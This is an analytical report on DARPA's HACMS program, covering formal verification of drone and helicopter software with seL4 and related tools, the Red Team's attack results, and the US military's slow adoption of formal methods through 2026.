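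Splitting a proof up like this also saves a lot of computing time. *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (Cofer, Backes and colleagues, 2016) compared both approaches on the controller of a medical infusion pump. Analyzing the whole controller as a single model took more than an hour and proved 12 of 19 properties. The analysis took four and a half minutes when it used contracts between components.

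On the helicopter, the team used AGREE to check a more complicated set of rules about who may control the aircraft. The helicopter follows STANAG 4586, a standard that lets several ground stations share control of an aircraft. Each kind of message, such as one that sets a new waypoint or one that only moves the camera, requires a certain level of authority. The team verified that the helicopter ignores messages from a station whose level is too low, and that it grants a level only when its current state and the mission's permissions allow it.

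AGREE assumes that the lowest-level components meet their contracts. In the example above, engineers still have to show separately that the crypto component rejects forged commands. Cofer and colleagues mention model checking and testing as ways to do this, so a system-level proof may depend partly on ordinary tests. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) warns that tests and code reviews aren't exhaustive, and that a mistake in them can make AGREE's result wrong.

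### Resolute

Some evidence for a vehicle's security, such as a theorem about its kernel or an expert's review, doesn't fit into contracts. Resolute, another tool from Rockwell Collins and Minnesota, combines different kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that supports each claim with narrower claims or evidence. Engineers write general rules, and Resolute applies them to the AADL model.

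The team used Resolute to argue that the quadcopter's motor controller receives only messages that have passed through Decrypt, the component that decrypts them. Their rule checks every connection into a component. A connection is acceptable if it carries only sensor data, or if nothing can alter its data and its source is either Decrypt or another component that satisfies the same rule. Resolute worked backward from the motor controller to the navigation software, then to the software that handles commands, and finally to Decrypt. It found no unacceptable connection. Gacek and colleagues then tried a version of the model with a safety controller that could bypass Decrypt. The argument failed under the same rules, and Resolute flagged the bypass.

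The simplified model in this test had no loops, but the full model had seven times as many components and contained loops, which the rule couldn't handle. The team changed the rule to find every component that a message can reach before passing through Decrypt, then check that none of them has access to the motor controller.

Resolute can't judge whether the rules are sensible. One example rule from Gacek and colleagues counts a program's memory as protected if the model lists its operating system as "seL4". That rule relies on the whole kernel proof but includes none of the proof's conditions. Gacek and colleagues acknowledge that experts still have to review the argument.

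### CAmkES and Trusted Build

AGREE and Resolute analyze a model, so their results apply to the vehicle only if the running software has exactly the connections in the model. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that a system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. A mistake in setting them up could open a path that isn't in the model, so the team generated the setup automatically.

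A tool called Trusted Build reads the AADL model and generates the operating system's configuration, the schedules and the code that carries messages between programs. It supports seL4, eChronos, Linux and VxWorks, a commercial real-time operating system. The team verified the code for sending messages on seL4, but most of Trusted Build is unverified. Engineers still use this approach. Hatcliff (2025) describes HAMR, a newer tool of this kind that Collins Aerospace is using in an experimental version of a military drone system.

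CAmkES is a framework for building seL4 systems from components. An engineer describes the components and their connections, and CAmkES generates the connecting code and an exact list of the capabilities each component will hold. It also generates Isabelle/HOL proofs about its own output. One shows that the capabilities allow the same communication between components as the engineer's description. Another shows that a remote procedure call, in which one component runs a function that belongs to another, has the same effect as running the function directly. As of 2018, there were no such proofs for the code for the other two kinds of connection, shared memory and event signals.

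### The helicopter

The Unmanned Little Bird helicopter is 32 feet long and weighs 4,700 pounds. Like the later quadcopter, it has a flight computer and a mission computer. The mission computer originally ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux, and the flight computer ran 20,000 lines of C as a single loop that repeated 50 times a second. The mission software alone was about ten times the size of seL4, whose proof of functional correctness took about 20 person-years, so nobody could have proved all of it correct during HACMS.

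The team used a method that Launchbury named "seismic security retrofit", after the practice of strengthening old buildings against earthquakes. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes four steps, in a simplified version of what Boeing did to the mission computer:

1. **Put everything in one virtual machine.** The old software and its copy of Linux run unchanged on top of seL4. This adds no security, because an attacker who breaks in still controls all of the software, but it prepares for the next step.
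2. **Split it up.** One virtual machine now handles the ground station and another handles camera-based navigation. A small separate component gives both of them access to the network. Engineers add only the channels that these parts need and keep them as narrow as possible. A finer division would isolate the parts better, but it would take more work and slow down communication.
3. **Rewrite the critical parts.** Components written in Ivory take over communication with the ground station, cryptography and the mission manager. They run directly on seL4, so an attacker can no longer reach them through flaws in Linux. The camera and WiFi software stays in its Linux virtual machine.
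4. **Assess the whole.** Engineers ask what an attacker could do after taking over each component. The network component, for instance, is ordinary C code. Someone who hijacked it could alter or insert network packets, but the vehicle accepts only properly encrypted and authenticated commands, so false ones would fail the check.

The work on the helicopter took all three phases of the program. By March 2014 seL4 was running on the helicopter's hardware, with the original software in a virtual machine. In the second phase Boeing rewrote part of the mission software in Ivory and added the components for authentication and levels of authority. The helicopter flew with this software in July 2015, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. In the third phase the engineers rewrote the flight computer's outer control loops and its code for input and output. Boeing had also moved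 the flight computer's software to VxWorks, which increased it to about 40,000 lines.

Engineers from Boeing's defense business and research division did most of this work, with some support from the researchers. This is one of the program's more important results, because experts in formal methods were scarce. The experts did the difficult proofs once, for the kernel, and built much of the rest of their knowledge into tools. People who knew the helicopter could then use the tools without writing proofs themselves.

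### Why a hijacked camera can't give commands

An attacker with complete control of the Linux virtual machine that runs the camera could not directly overwrite the mission manager or read the cryptographic keys. The virtual machine holds no capabilities for the memory of other components, so seL4 blocks both attempts. Breaking out of Linux into the program that runs the virtual machine would not help, because that program has the same limits. A device that writes directly to memory could bypass these limits, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* points to hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach.

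The attacker could also try to send commands to the flight computer. But the virtual machine has no connection to the component that communicates with the flight computer, and it doesn't have the key needed to forge a command from the ground station.

The attacker can still send false navigation data to the mission manager through the one channel that the camera software is supposed to use. Isolation doesn't prevent this, so the protection depends on the mission manager's checks of the data it receives. Ivory ensures that bad data can't corrupt the mission manager's memory, but it doesn't ensure that the checks catch all data that is false but plausible. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) makes a similar point about the quadcopter's autopilot, whose guarantee covers malformed messages but not harmful ones in the correct format. The hijacked camera can't issue commands, but it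 might still influence the flight through software that relies on its data.

### How far the proofs reached

The level of assurance varied greatly from one part of the vehicles to another:

| Part | What the team established |
|---|---|
| seL4, on both mission computers | Functional correctness and isolation, but not for every version of the kernel |
| Ivory code | Memory safety |
| Helicopter's geofence and its check for being on the ground | Functional correctness, according to Fisher and colleagues |
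| eChronos, on the quadcopter's flight computer | Certain properties of the code, by model checking |
| VxWorks, on the helicopter's flight computer | No proof |
| Network component | No proof, only careful programming |
| Linux and the camera software | No proof; the team expected vulnerabilities |

Even the kernel probably flew without its full set of proofs. seL4 uses the processor's virtualization features to run Linux in a virtual machine. In 2018 the ARM version that used these features had a proof of functional correctness, but only the ARM version without them had the complete set of proofs, including the security theorems. The proofs at that time covered only ARM, and the helicopter's original mission computer had an x86 processor. If Boeing kept that processor, no proof covered the helicopter's kernel. Fisher and colleagues also report that the quadcopter's kernel gained real-time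 extensions in the third phase, while seL4's real-time version had no complete proof of functional correctness until 2026. None of this means that the isolation failed, but strictly speaking, the theorems applied to a closely related kernel and not to the ones that flew.

The helicopter kept VxWorks because of the particular flight computer it used. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stands between the flight computer and the outside world. A remote attacker would have to get past the mission computer before exploiting a flaw in VxWorks.

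The team also limited what they set out to prove by treating every command from an authorized user as legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft. They thought it was wrong to restrict in advance what a military operator may do. An attacker who steals an operator's identity can therefore do anything the operator can.

No single theorem covered a whole vehicle. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* states that the proofs about the kernel and components were still linked only informally to the security analysis of the complete system, although it describes a full theorem as feasible. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) quotes Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins as saying that the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". The technical papers, including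 the one he co-wrote, don't support such a broad claim.

Even with a complete chain of proofs, the method would work best for properties that depend on how the parts of a system are connected, such as the rule that the camera can't send commands. No arrangement of partitions can guarantee that the autopilot steers around a hill, because that depends on what the autopilot computes.

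## What did the attack tests show, and which weaknesses remained?

The HACMS proofs covered only parts of each vehicle and depended on assumptions about the rest. DARPA hired a Red Team from three organizations to test whether whole vehicles could resist an attack. Draper Laboratory, a nonprofit engineering company, led the team. Assured Information Security, a security firm, carried out most of the attacks, and Oxford University contributed a model checker. The team's final report, Draper's *The Fracture Project* (2017), praises the program highly but lists weaknesses that the developers' and DARPA's accounts leave out.

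### The original vehicles

The Red Team had six weeks for its baseline attacks on the unmodified vehicles, with full access to their documentation and source code. According to Fisher and colleagues, the team hijacked the quadcopter in flight. The team connected to it, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer, and then flew it themselves. Fisher and colleagues weren't surprised, because the manufacturer had probably cared more about ensuring that someone could always control the quadcopter than about keeping strangers out.

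According to Cofer and colleagues, the attackers broke into the helicopter within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory errors in third-party components. They could then have crashed it or sent it anywhere. DARPA says Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks.

The Red Team passed its findings to the developers. The program ruled some of the flaws out of scope, and the developers used the rest to guide their work.

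### Six weeks after each phase

The Air Team delivered its first rebuilt quadcopter after 16 months. The Red Team again had six weeks and all the source code, this time to try to disrupt the quadcopter wirelessly. The team failed to break in, and a penetration tester at DARPA said the quadcopter was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

Draper Laboratory reports that its analysts found a security flaw in an early version of the quadcopter's new communication software while they were preparing to model it. The software was open to a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. Memory safety doesn't prevent this, and neither does checking only that the message originally came from the ground station. The analysts then showed that their model checker could find the same attack, both in a model built by hand and in one that a tool had extracted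 from the C code.

The test at the end of the second phase was much harder on the defenders. It included the helicopter, which the Red Team attacked at a Boeing site in Arizona in the summer of 2015. On both aircraft, the attackers received root access (full administrator rights) to the Linux partition that ran the camera software, so they could run any code there without first breaking in. After another six weeks, they had found no way into either aircraft from outside, and they had failed to escape the Linux partition or disrupt the flight controls from inside it. In one test, they launched a full-scale attack from the partition while the quadcopter was in the air. They destroyed the camera application, but everything the quadcopter needed to fly kept working.

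Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) quotes Fisher's reaction to the helicopter test: "It's consistent with the theorem, but it's good to check." The theorem about seL4 doesn't establish that Boeing's engineers connected the partitions correctly, that no device could bypass the kernel and write to memory, or that the kernel on the helicopter behaved like the version with the proofs. The failed attack is evidence on all three points. I think it was the most informative of the HACMS tests, because it put the attackers next to the barrier that the whole design relied on.

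### Attacks in flight

In February 2017 the helicopter flew itself around some hills near Mesa, Arizona, while malicious software attacked its mission computer. Cofer and colleagues describe two attacks:

- **An infected USB device.** A dishonest maintenance worker could have plugged this into the socket that normally held a drive for logging data. Its virus tried to spread from the logging software to the rest of the mission computer and disable the camera.
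- **Malicious camera software.** This imitated an attack by a supplier. The software tried to change the helicopter's waypoints and send it into airspace that was off limits for the exercise.

Neither attack achieved its aim. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that some subsystems were compromised, but the helicopter stayed safe and the safety pilot never touched the controls. Each attack had a set route and goal, so these flights were closer to demonstrations than to an open-ended search for flaws. The team ran a similar demonstration with the quadcopter, in which attackers took complete control of an unsecured version but failed with the same attacks against the secured version.

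Accounts differ on how many people were aboard the helicopter. DARPA describes two test pilots and says the program was confident enough to risk their lives. The papers by people who worked on HACMS mention a single safety pilot in both the 2015 flight tests and the 2017 flight. DARPA may mean another flight, but it also repeats a remark that Fisher and colleagues attribute to the one safety pilot in 2015, that the new software made no difference to the handling, so one pilot is more likely. The number doesn't affect the security result, but it is a reason to treat DARPA's page as a loose summary.

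### The DEF CON challenge

In August 2021 DARPA let the public try to hack a working quadcopter at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, brought the quadcopter with flight disabled. According to Aerospace Village's *DEFCON 29*, the organizers' program, participants got WiFi access to an isolated virtual machine on the mission computer. They had to break out of it and read or overwrite the encryption keys that protected the quadcopter's telemetry.

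Nobody succeeded, DARPA's Ray Richards, who had managed HACMS, told Air Force Magazine (*DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*). Participants could crash the camera software or the whole virtual machine, but the ground station would still have controlled the quadcopter and could have restarted the virtual machine remotely. Gernot (2021) announced in *seL4 defeats DEF CON hackers* that the kernel had "defeated the hackers comprehensively".

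This result adds little to the 2015 test. The event was open for six hours on each of two days, whereas the Red Team had six weeks. The challenge also covered only escape from a virtual machine, where the design had its strongest proofs. Its one advantage was that the attackers didn't work for DARPA.

### Three verdicts

The best-known summaries of these tests are hard to square with each other:

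- DARPA writes of the helicopter, "To this day, the system has yet to be successfully hacked."
- Cofer and colleagues write that the Red Team found no exploitable vulnerabilities "in the re-engineered portions of either aircraft".
- Draper Laboratory writes that "vulnerabilities in these systems remained at the end of the program".

The Red Team confirmed the main technical claim. It found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the formally verified components it examined in the last phase. It judged the final vehicles resilient against most attacks, to a degree rarely seen even in hardened systems already in service. Cofer and colleagues quote this praise but not the weaknesses, which Draper Laboratory sorts into three categories.

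**Wrong specifications.** Some specifications didn't match what people intuitively wanted, much as when an engineer writes down 1,000 meters for 1,000 feet. The Red Team got an aircraft to violate its geofence. It also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the software had a poor model of how quickly the vehicle could slow down. Draper Laboratory doesn't identify the software involved, but Carnegie Mellon University's *High-Assurance SPIRAL* (2017) shows how such a crash can happen despite a correct proof. The university's researchers built a run-time monitor, a small program that watches a vehicle and overrides it when it nears a stated limit. They used it on a ground robot and a car to stop a malicious operator from driving into an obstacle. For an obstacle that stands still, the monitor lets the vehicle accelerate only if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

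d > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

Here v is the vehicle's speed, A its maximum acceleration, b its braking power, and ε the longest time between two decisions by the controller. The formula covers the worst case, in which the vehicle accelerates as hard as it can until the next decision. It travels εv + Aε²/2 in that time and reaches a speed of v + Aε. It then needs another (v + Aε)²/2b to stop. Adding the two distances gives the right-hand side.

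For a vehicle moving at 10 meters per second, with A = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and a decision every 0.02 seconds, the formula requires about 10.3 meters. If loose gravel limits braking to 2.5 m/s², the vehicle needs about 20 meters to stop. When it starts braking at the 10.3-meter limit, it therefore hits the obstacle at about 7 meters per second. The proof is still correct, because it shows only that the vehicle stops in time if it can brake at rate b. The Carnegie Mellon researchers knew that models can be wrong, and their method can generate monitors that compare the vehicle's actual motion with the model. But here a monitor would detect the mismatch only once the vehicle was braking, when the emergency response was already under way.

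**Communications.** The program decided early on to leave out many aspects of communications security. Draper Laboratory found that nearly every critical communications weakness in the original vehicles had a critical counterpart in the final ones. Draper didn't blame the HACMS tools, because nobody had claimed that they proved the cryptography secure.

Non-experts couldn't always tell what a tool had been verified to do, so they could overestimate its guarantees and build an insecure system. Tools that hide proofs from their users can also hide the conditions under which those proofs hold. This qualifies one of the program's best results, that Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter.

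### How far scope explains the difference

The builders' statement covers only the parts of two aircraft that they had re-engineered. This resolves much of the apparent contradiction, because the statement doesn't cover the ground vehicle that crashed or old software such as the camera's Linux system.

But some of the discrepancy remains. According to Cofer and colleagues, by the third phase the new technologies made up all of the quadcopter's software, including its communications and its geofence. The geofence violation happened on an aircraft, and the communications flaws were found in the vehicles with newly written software. So the builders' statement seems to be true only if "exploitable vulnerabilities" excludes both wrong specifications and anything the program had ruled out of scope. Researchers can defend using the term that way because their project was about implementation errors,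 but a military buyer would probably read it more broadly.

DARPA's statement is also defensible if "the system" means only the helicopter and "hacked" means that someone broke out of a partition or took control. It would be false as a claim about all the HACMS vehicles, because making a vehicle crash into obstacles is a successful attack by any ordinary standard.

The builders also worked to narrower rules than the program's original ones. Under the original rules, an attack succeeded if it kept the users from achieving their mission, which a radio jammer can do. Cofer and colleagues required only that the aircraft detect a lost link or a flood of messages and respond in a planned way, which is reasonable because no software can prevent jamming.

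The exclusion of communications security is more serious. The argument that a hijacked camera can't command the helicopter holds only if the cryptography works and only the ground station has the key. An attacker who can forge radio commands can command the helicopter without hijacking the camera. Draper Laboratory's public report describes the remaining flaws as critical but doesn't reveal whether they allowed this.

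### What the tests could not establish

In some ways the tests were unusually demanding, because the team started with the complete source code, the design documents and an administrator's rights on the target, which real attackers rarely have. The results can also be compared with a baseline, since the same team broke into the original helicopter within an hour but failed to break into the new one in six weeks.

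However, the original vehicles were a weak baseline. The quadcopter accepted unencrypted commands, and Boeing had designed the helicopter for safety, not security. The developers then encrypted the communications, divided up the software, and received a list of flaws from the Red Team. None of this required formal verification. DARPA didn't give a second team the same money, vehicles and list of flaws and ask it to use the best conventional methods. The tests therefore show that the complete HACMS package worked much better than almost no security, but not how much of the improvement came from formal verification. The test with root access comes closest to isolating seL4's contribution, but no one ran the same test on a well-built kernel without a proof.

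DARPA also relied on one Red Team for the whole program. Cofer and colleagues call its members "friendly adversaries", who worked with the developers throughout to make each version better than the last. This was a good way to improve the vehicles, but the final assessment would have been better done by attackers who hadn't seen the design before and would look for different things.

The Red Team's own formal analysis was also narrow. The team proved that a small LED-blinking program written in Galois's languages behaves correctly. It also confirmed that Tower's rules for running tasks side by side prevent deadlocks and similar errors, but only for numbers of threads and variables taken from a few example programs. Almost all the independent evidence about the complete vehicles comes from break-in attempts that lasted a few weeks each. Failing to find a flaw in that time is weak evidence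 that none exists, which was the original argument for using proofs.

Outsiders can't tell from the public record which aircraft broke through its geofence or how serious each communications flaw was. Draper Laboratory's public report covers the attack results in about a page, and its detailed assessments of the vehicles remain unpublished.

### Attacks that use only valid commands

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* examines the risk in accepting every command from an authorized user, as the HACMS builders did. The attacker in this study controls the ground station as well as some of the drone's less trusted software, and sends only correctly formatted, authenticated commands. The study uses ArduPilot and PX4, two popular autopilots that HACMS didn't build, and describes three attacks:

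- **Unsafe settings.** PX4 accepts a limit on how fast the drone may pitch of up to 1,800 degrees per second. Earlier research had found that with certain other settings turned up high, 221 degrees per second is enough to cause a crash. The default limit is 220.
- **A command at the wrong time.** ArduPilot's documentation states that the parachute must not open while the drone is climbing, but the software didn't enforce this.
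- **Leftover waypoints.** Some software mishandles a mission that contains more waypoints than the ground station announced. In one real incident, a pilot resent some waypoints by accident, and the drone later began to follow the old mission in place of the new one.

An authentication check would accept all of these commands, and even perfect isolation between partitions would not stop them. The researchers added a run-time monitor called DATUM, which checks each command against rules about its values, its timing and the drone's state. An attacker who controlled the drone's operating system could otherwise bypass the monitor, so the researchers used seL4 to separate the network software from the monitor and the autopilot, so that every command has to pass the check.

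DATUM detected all three attacks. The average message delay rose from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds with ArduPilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds with PX4, mostly because of the isolation. But the researchers ran everything in simulation and tested only attacks they had already written rules for.

Such rules are difficult to write, as the study's example for the pitch limit shows. It caps the limit at the product of three other settings, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. One of those settings is zero by default, so the rule as printed would reject every positive limit, including PX4's default of 220 degrees per second. With positive weights, it would also allow faster pitching as the other settings rise, even though high values of two of them made 221 degrees per second dangerous. The formula is only an illustration, but enforcing it perfectly would not correct these errors.

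A sensible rule can also block a useful action. The researchers point out that a skilled operator might break the rules and open the parachute to slow the drone and avoid a head-on collision, so they let engineers adjust the rules.

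## Did the US military adopt the method?

By late 2026 the US military had used HACMS methods in several projects, most of them small, but had not made them a normal part of how it buys software. One reason is that DARPA only funds research and demonstrations. The Army, Navy and Air Force buy the equipment through program offices, each of which manages the budget and contracts for a particular system. DARPA can offer these offices a tool but can't order them to use it.

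### After the demonstrations

In the last phase of HACMS, researchers began working with other vehicles and with organizations that might adopt the results. They wanted to show that the method worked on more than just one quadcopter and one helicopter, Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program*. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) mentions later work on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. In May 2017, DARPA awarded Rockwell Collins a contract to apply the methods to more military systems, according to Defense Daily's *Rockwell Collins Wins DARPA Cyber Security Contract For New Platforms*.

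Fisher credits HACMS with prompting a clause in the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, which became law in August 2018. The clause directed the Defense Department to study "methods and tools developed under various programs such as the HACMS program". The study requirement did not commit the department to buying anything, and seven years later a Senate committee was still asking for a plan.

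### Programs for ordinary software

The HACMS researchers had mostly written new code with verification in mind. The services depend on large amounts of old code, and few of their contractors' engineers have ever used a proof assistant. DARPA's later programs each took on part of this problem. Fisher (2025), in *Towards Resilient Systems in an Increasingly Hostile World*, and Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025), in *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, describe what they added:

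- **CASE** (Cyber Assured Systems Engineering) gave systems engineers tools for designing in resistance to attack from the start.
- **SafeDocs** produced verified parsers, the code that reads incoming files and messages.
- **ARCOS** (Automated Rapid Certification of Software) automates the evaluation of evidence about software, so that certifiers can decide sooner whether the risk of using it is acceptable.
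- **AMP** (Assured Micropatching) repairs programs whose source code is lost, and supplies evidence that the patch is sound.
- **V-SPELLS** replaces old code with verified code one piece at a time.
- **PROVERS** builds proof tools for ordinary software developers.

CASE is the most direct successor to HACMS. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (Cofer 2022) describes its aim as making the HACMS approach "repeatable, scalable, more incremental". Collins Aerospace held the final demonstration in December 2021 on one of its military avionics systems. The engineers wanted to let pilots and soldiers connect tablets by WiFi, but this would also give attackers a new way in, so they routed the wireless traffic through a gateway that ran Linux on seL4. The gateway checked that each tablet was running the right software, filtered their messages, and monitored for false reports of other aircraft.

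CASE also narrowed a gap in the HACMS argument. Trusted Build, the tool that generated the HACMS systems from their models, was mostly unverified. Its successor, HAMR, comes with a proof that the code has a path for every connection in the model and no other paths between components. Ruling out extra paths matters more for security, because one could let a hijacked camera reach the flight computer.

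Collins and its partners are applying HAMR to the company's Rapid Edge mission system under PROVERS, according to abstracts from the seL4 Summit (2026), a meeting of the kernel's developers and users.

### The push since 2025

Christine Wormuth, then Secretary of the Army, flew in an autonomous Black Hawk helicopter in July 2024 and afterwards asked how the Army could keep such aircraft from being hacked. Mills and colleagues report that DARPA's director answered by telling her about HACMS, which had given its final demonstration more than seven years earlier. Mills was the Army's adviser to the director. The same article describes the joint successes of DARPA and the Army as "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services".

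DARPA began to push harder for adoption in 2025. *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) reported that DARPA officials were "nudging" Pentagon managers to use tools that were sitting idle. Some tools had reached formal acquisition programs, but adoption was limited. Fisher, by then the director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, blamed "learned helplessness". In her view, officials had come to believe that they couldn't prevent software flaws, so they paid billions of dollars to fix them after attacks.

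That June, DARPA announced the Capstones, projects that it funds jointly with the services. The first is on the MQ-9 Reaper, a drone built by General Atomics. Under the plan described in *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With DOD Cybersecurity* (Lopez, 2025), a Red Team attacks the existing system, engineers retrofit it, and a Red Team attacks it again. Each project is to run for about 24 months and measure the gain in security and the cost, time and expertise that the retrofit takes. HACMS had shown that a retrofit could work, but not what an ordinary program office would need to carry one out. Like the HACMS tests, however, the two attacks can't separate the effect of formal methods from that of ordinary security improvements.

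According to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025), the Air Force chose the Reaper because the technical and cultural obstacles were lower there than elsewhere. This is sensible for a first project, but success would be weaker evidence about harder cases. DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) reports that the Air Force lost dozens of the drones in the Iran war and now wants a cheaper successor much sooner, so the retrofit's main value may lie in what the Air Force can reuse on the successor.

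The Army has considered applying its Capstone to an entire acquisition line instead of one vehicle, and DARPA is also working with the Navy and NASA. A related program, the Accelerator, gives seed money to toolmakers who team up with defense contractors. GrantExec's listing of the solicitation, *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, gives December 2025 as the start date for the Capstone's 18-month projects, so they should end around mid-2027. As of April 2026, DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* page described goals but no results, and DARPA does not appear to have published any since.

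### The Senate's instruction and the Pentagon's answer

In July 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee directed the Secretary of Defense to write a strategy for moving DARPA's research on formal methods into production across the department. The instruction is in the report accompanying the Senate's defense bill, *S. 2296* (2025). Such reports don't have the force of law, but departments usually follow them.

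Forrest Shull, who is in charge of advanced computing and software at the Pentagon, described its progress in a May 2026 presentation, *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026). His strategy is to establish what formal methods cost and achieve in defense work, fit them into programs' existing software development, and give contractors reasons to use them. Ten months after the Senate's instruction, the strategy slide was still marked "pre-decisional", and Shull asked his audience what was missing from it. No final version appears to be public.

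Shull also counted more than 20 successful transitions of DARPA's technology to acquisition programs. This is real adoption, but the number is hard to interpret because he didn't name the programs or say how much of their software was verified. One transition might involve a single parser and another a whole mission computer. By rough comparison, more than 80 programs had adopted a faster software-buying procedure that the Pentagon introduced in 2020. A new procedure is much easier to adopt than a proof tool, but the comparison suggests that policy can spread quickly through the department once written.

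Abstracts from the seL4 Summit describe some current projects. The Air Force Research Laboratory and MIT Lincoln Laboratory have created satellite software that runs on seL4. A contractor, DornerWorks, is writing a virtual machine for it so that satellite builders can first run all their old software inside the virtual machine and then move applications out one at a time, much as Boeing did with the helicopter. Another company has built proofs of concept for Army ground robots, and DornerWorks has put seL4 on the Throwbot, a small reconnaissance robot that soldiers and police throw into buildings. These are mostly development projects, and none of the abstracts mentions a large order from a military service.

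### A ladder of assurance

Shull proposes that programs adopt formal methods in steps, with a product at each step that the government can require in a contract:

| Level | What the contractor delivers |
|---|---|
| 1 | A description of the system's architecture, extracted automatically |
| 2 | Descriptions of all valid inputs at every interface, also produced automatically |
| 3 | A certificate of memory safety, for each module and for the whole system |
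| 4 | Models, and proofs of stated properties |
| 5 | Specifications of functional correctness, with proofs of security against a defined threat model |

DARPA was also working on how to match the level of assurance to a system's mission and budget. It asked for suggestions in *RFI: Levels of Resilience through Formal Methods* (2026), which was open from May 4 to June 12.

The ladder would make it much easier to start. An office could reach the first level without employing anyone who can write a proof, and pay for higher levels only where a failure would be serious. The Ivory code from HACMS would correspond roughly to level 3, and seL4 to level 5.

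But the lower levels guarantee much less than a buyer might expect from the helicopter tests. A list of valid inputs gives no protection until someone builds a parser that rejects all the others. Memory safety wouldn't have kept the HACMS aircraft inside its geofence. If most programs stop at level 3, the Pentagon could truthfully report that it uses formal methods widely, even though few of its systems would have a proof that they do what they should.

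### Why adoption was slow

Shull names four barriers to adoption: the difficulty of integrating the tools and experts into a project, a shortage of skilled people, a mistaken belief that the method costs too much and takes too long, and a lack of policy that rewards its use.

The policy gap affects contractors because they build what their contracts specify. Shull asked industry how the government should write requirements for a cyber resilience upgrade, monitor the work, and tell whether it had succeeded. Until the government can answer these questions, a bidder who includes formal verification mostly looks more expensive than one who doesn't. Program managers also have to pay for verification now, while the benefit is an attack that fails years later, possibly after they have left the job. One lesson Fisher drew from Amazon Web Services is that it is easier to persuade managers to invest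 in performance than in security.

Certification can add to the cost of using formal methods instead of reducing it. DARPA estimates that testing takes 12 to 18 months in a typical software upgrade of an older weapon. The system also needs an "authority to operate", an official decision that its security risk is acceptable. DARPA hopes that evidence from formal methods will shorten both processes, but it can do so only if evaluators accept a proof in place of some of the usual evidence. Otherwise the contractor has to produce both. June Andronick of Proofcraft found the same problem in a draft European standard for operating systems.

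Frequent updates also make adoption difficult. The Pentagon's faster procedure for buying software requires a working release at least once a year. Even small changes to seL4 sometimes led to long proof repairs, so a program that changes its software this often would need repairs that take much less work. PROVERS is meant to reduce that work.

Shull's claim that the cost is largely a misperception is only partly convincing. DARPA itself lists drawbacks that include a steep learning curve, unpolished tools, and significant time and effort at the start, though it argues that later savings make up for this. A Pentagon assessment in 2025 found benefits for cost, quality and schedule in one acquisition, but Shull gave no figures from it. The Capstones exist largely because the department lacks such figures. Until it has them, a manager who expects full proof to be expensive is probably right,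 although the first levels of the ladder may well be cheap.

The promised benefits are no better established. Three sources apply versions of the same figure to different quantities, and none explains how anyone arrived at it. DARPA writes that about 80% of the vulnerabilities in a public database are related to parsing. Fisher credits verified parsers with eliminating 80% of the vulnerabilities in reading data. Mills and colleagues cite a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods could eliminate 80 to 90% of all the military's cyber vulnerabilities.

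Martin Dehnel-Wild, chief scientist of Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, puts much of the blame on his own field. He calls the remaining obstacles "largely self-inflicted" in his abstract for the seL4 Summit, and lists a history of over-promising, tools that are painful to use, and a habit of staying in the lab. DARPA's claims support the complaint about over-promising. The agency says its tools can prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities "across nearly all existing and future DoD systems". The Red Team's final report on HACMS would give a careful buyer reason to doubt this.

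### Who moves first

A panel at the same summit discussed how these barriers can reinforce each other. Companies won't invest in mature tools until there is a market for them. The market won't grow until the authorities require formal verification. The authorities won't require it until the tools are mature and enough people can use them.

The Pentagon should be in a better position than most to break this deadlock, because it is a very large customer and writes the rules for its suppliers. But different parts of it control research money, purchases and rules. DARPA has spent more than a decade maturing the tools, but it can't create the market alone, and it has even issued a public request for information to find military systems that could use them. Major General Jake Kwon, a senior officer on the Army staff, told Mills and colleagues that formal methods should enter at the start of the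 requirements process, because the Army "can ill afford to retrofit" weapons already in the field. That would give contractors a reason to train people and buy tools. However, HACMS showed its results through retrofits, and the Capstone on the Reaper is another retrofit.

Requiring full proof immediately would probably fail, because too few engineers could do the work and contractors might respond by proving trivial properties. Requiring the lower levels seems more realistic. It would create some demand now, and the Pentagon could raise the standard as tools improve.

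### Is nine years normal for defense technology?

HACMS ended in 2017, but one could argue that nine years isn't long for the military. Weapons stay in service for decades, and even a routine software upgrade can spend more than a year in testing. The helicopter was also a demonstrator, so its success didn't give program offices a finished product. CASE held its final demonstration only at the end of 2021, and DARPA was still introducing PROVERS in *Show Us the Proof* (2023). The delay is much shorter than nine years if it is measured from when ordinary engineers could use the tools.

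This explains why there aren't large numbers of verified weapons, but it explains the lack of a decision less well. Writing a policy or measuring costs on a real program doesn't take decades of engineering. Congress ordered a study in 2018, yet the Pentagon began its cost-measuring projects only in 2025 and was still drafting its strategy in 2026. The reply also assumes that adoption is under way but slow. A stalled technology could also have a steady supply of pilot projects and few purchases after nine years.

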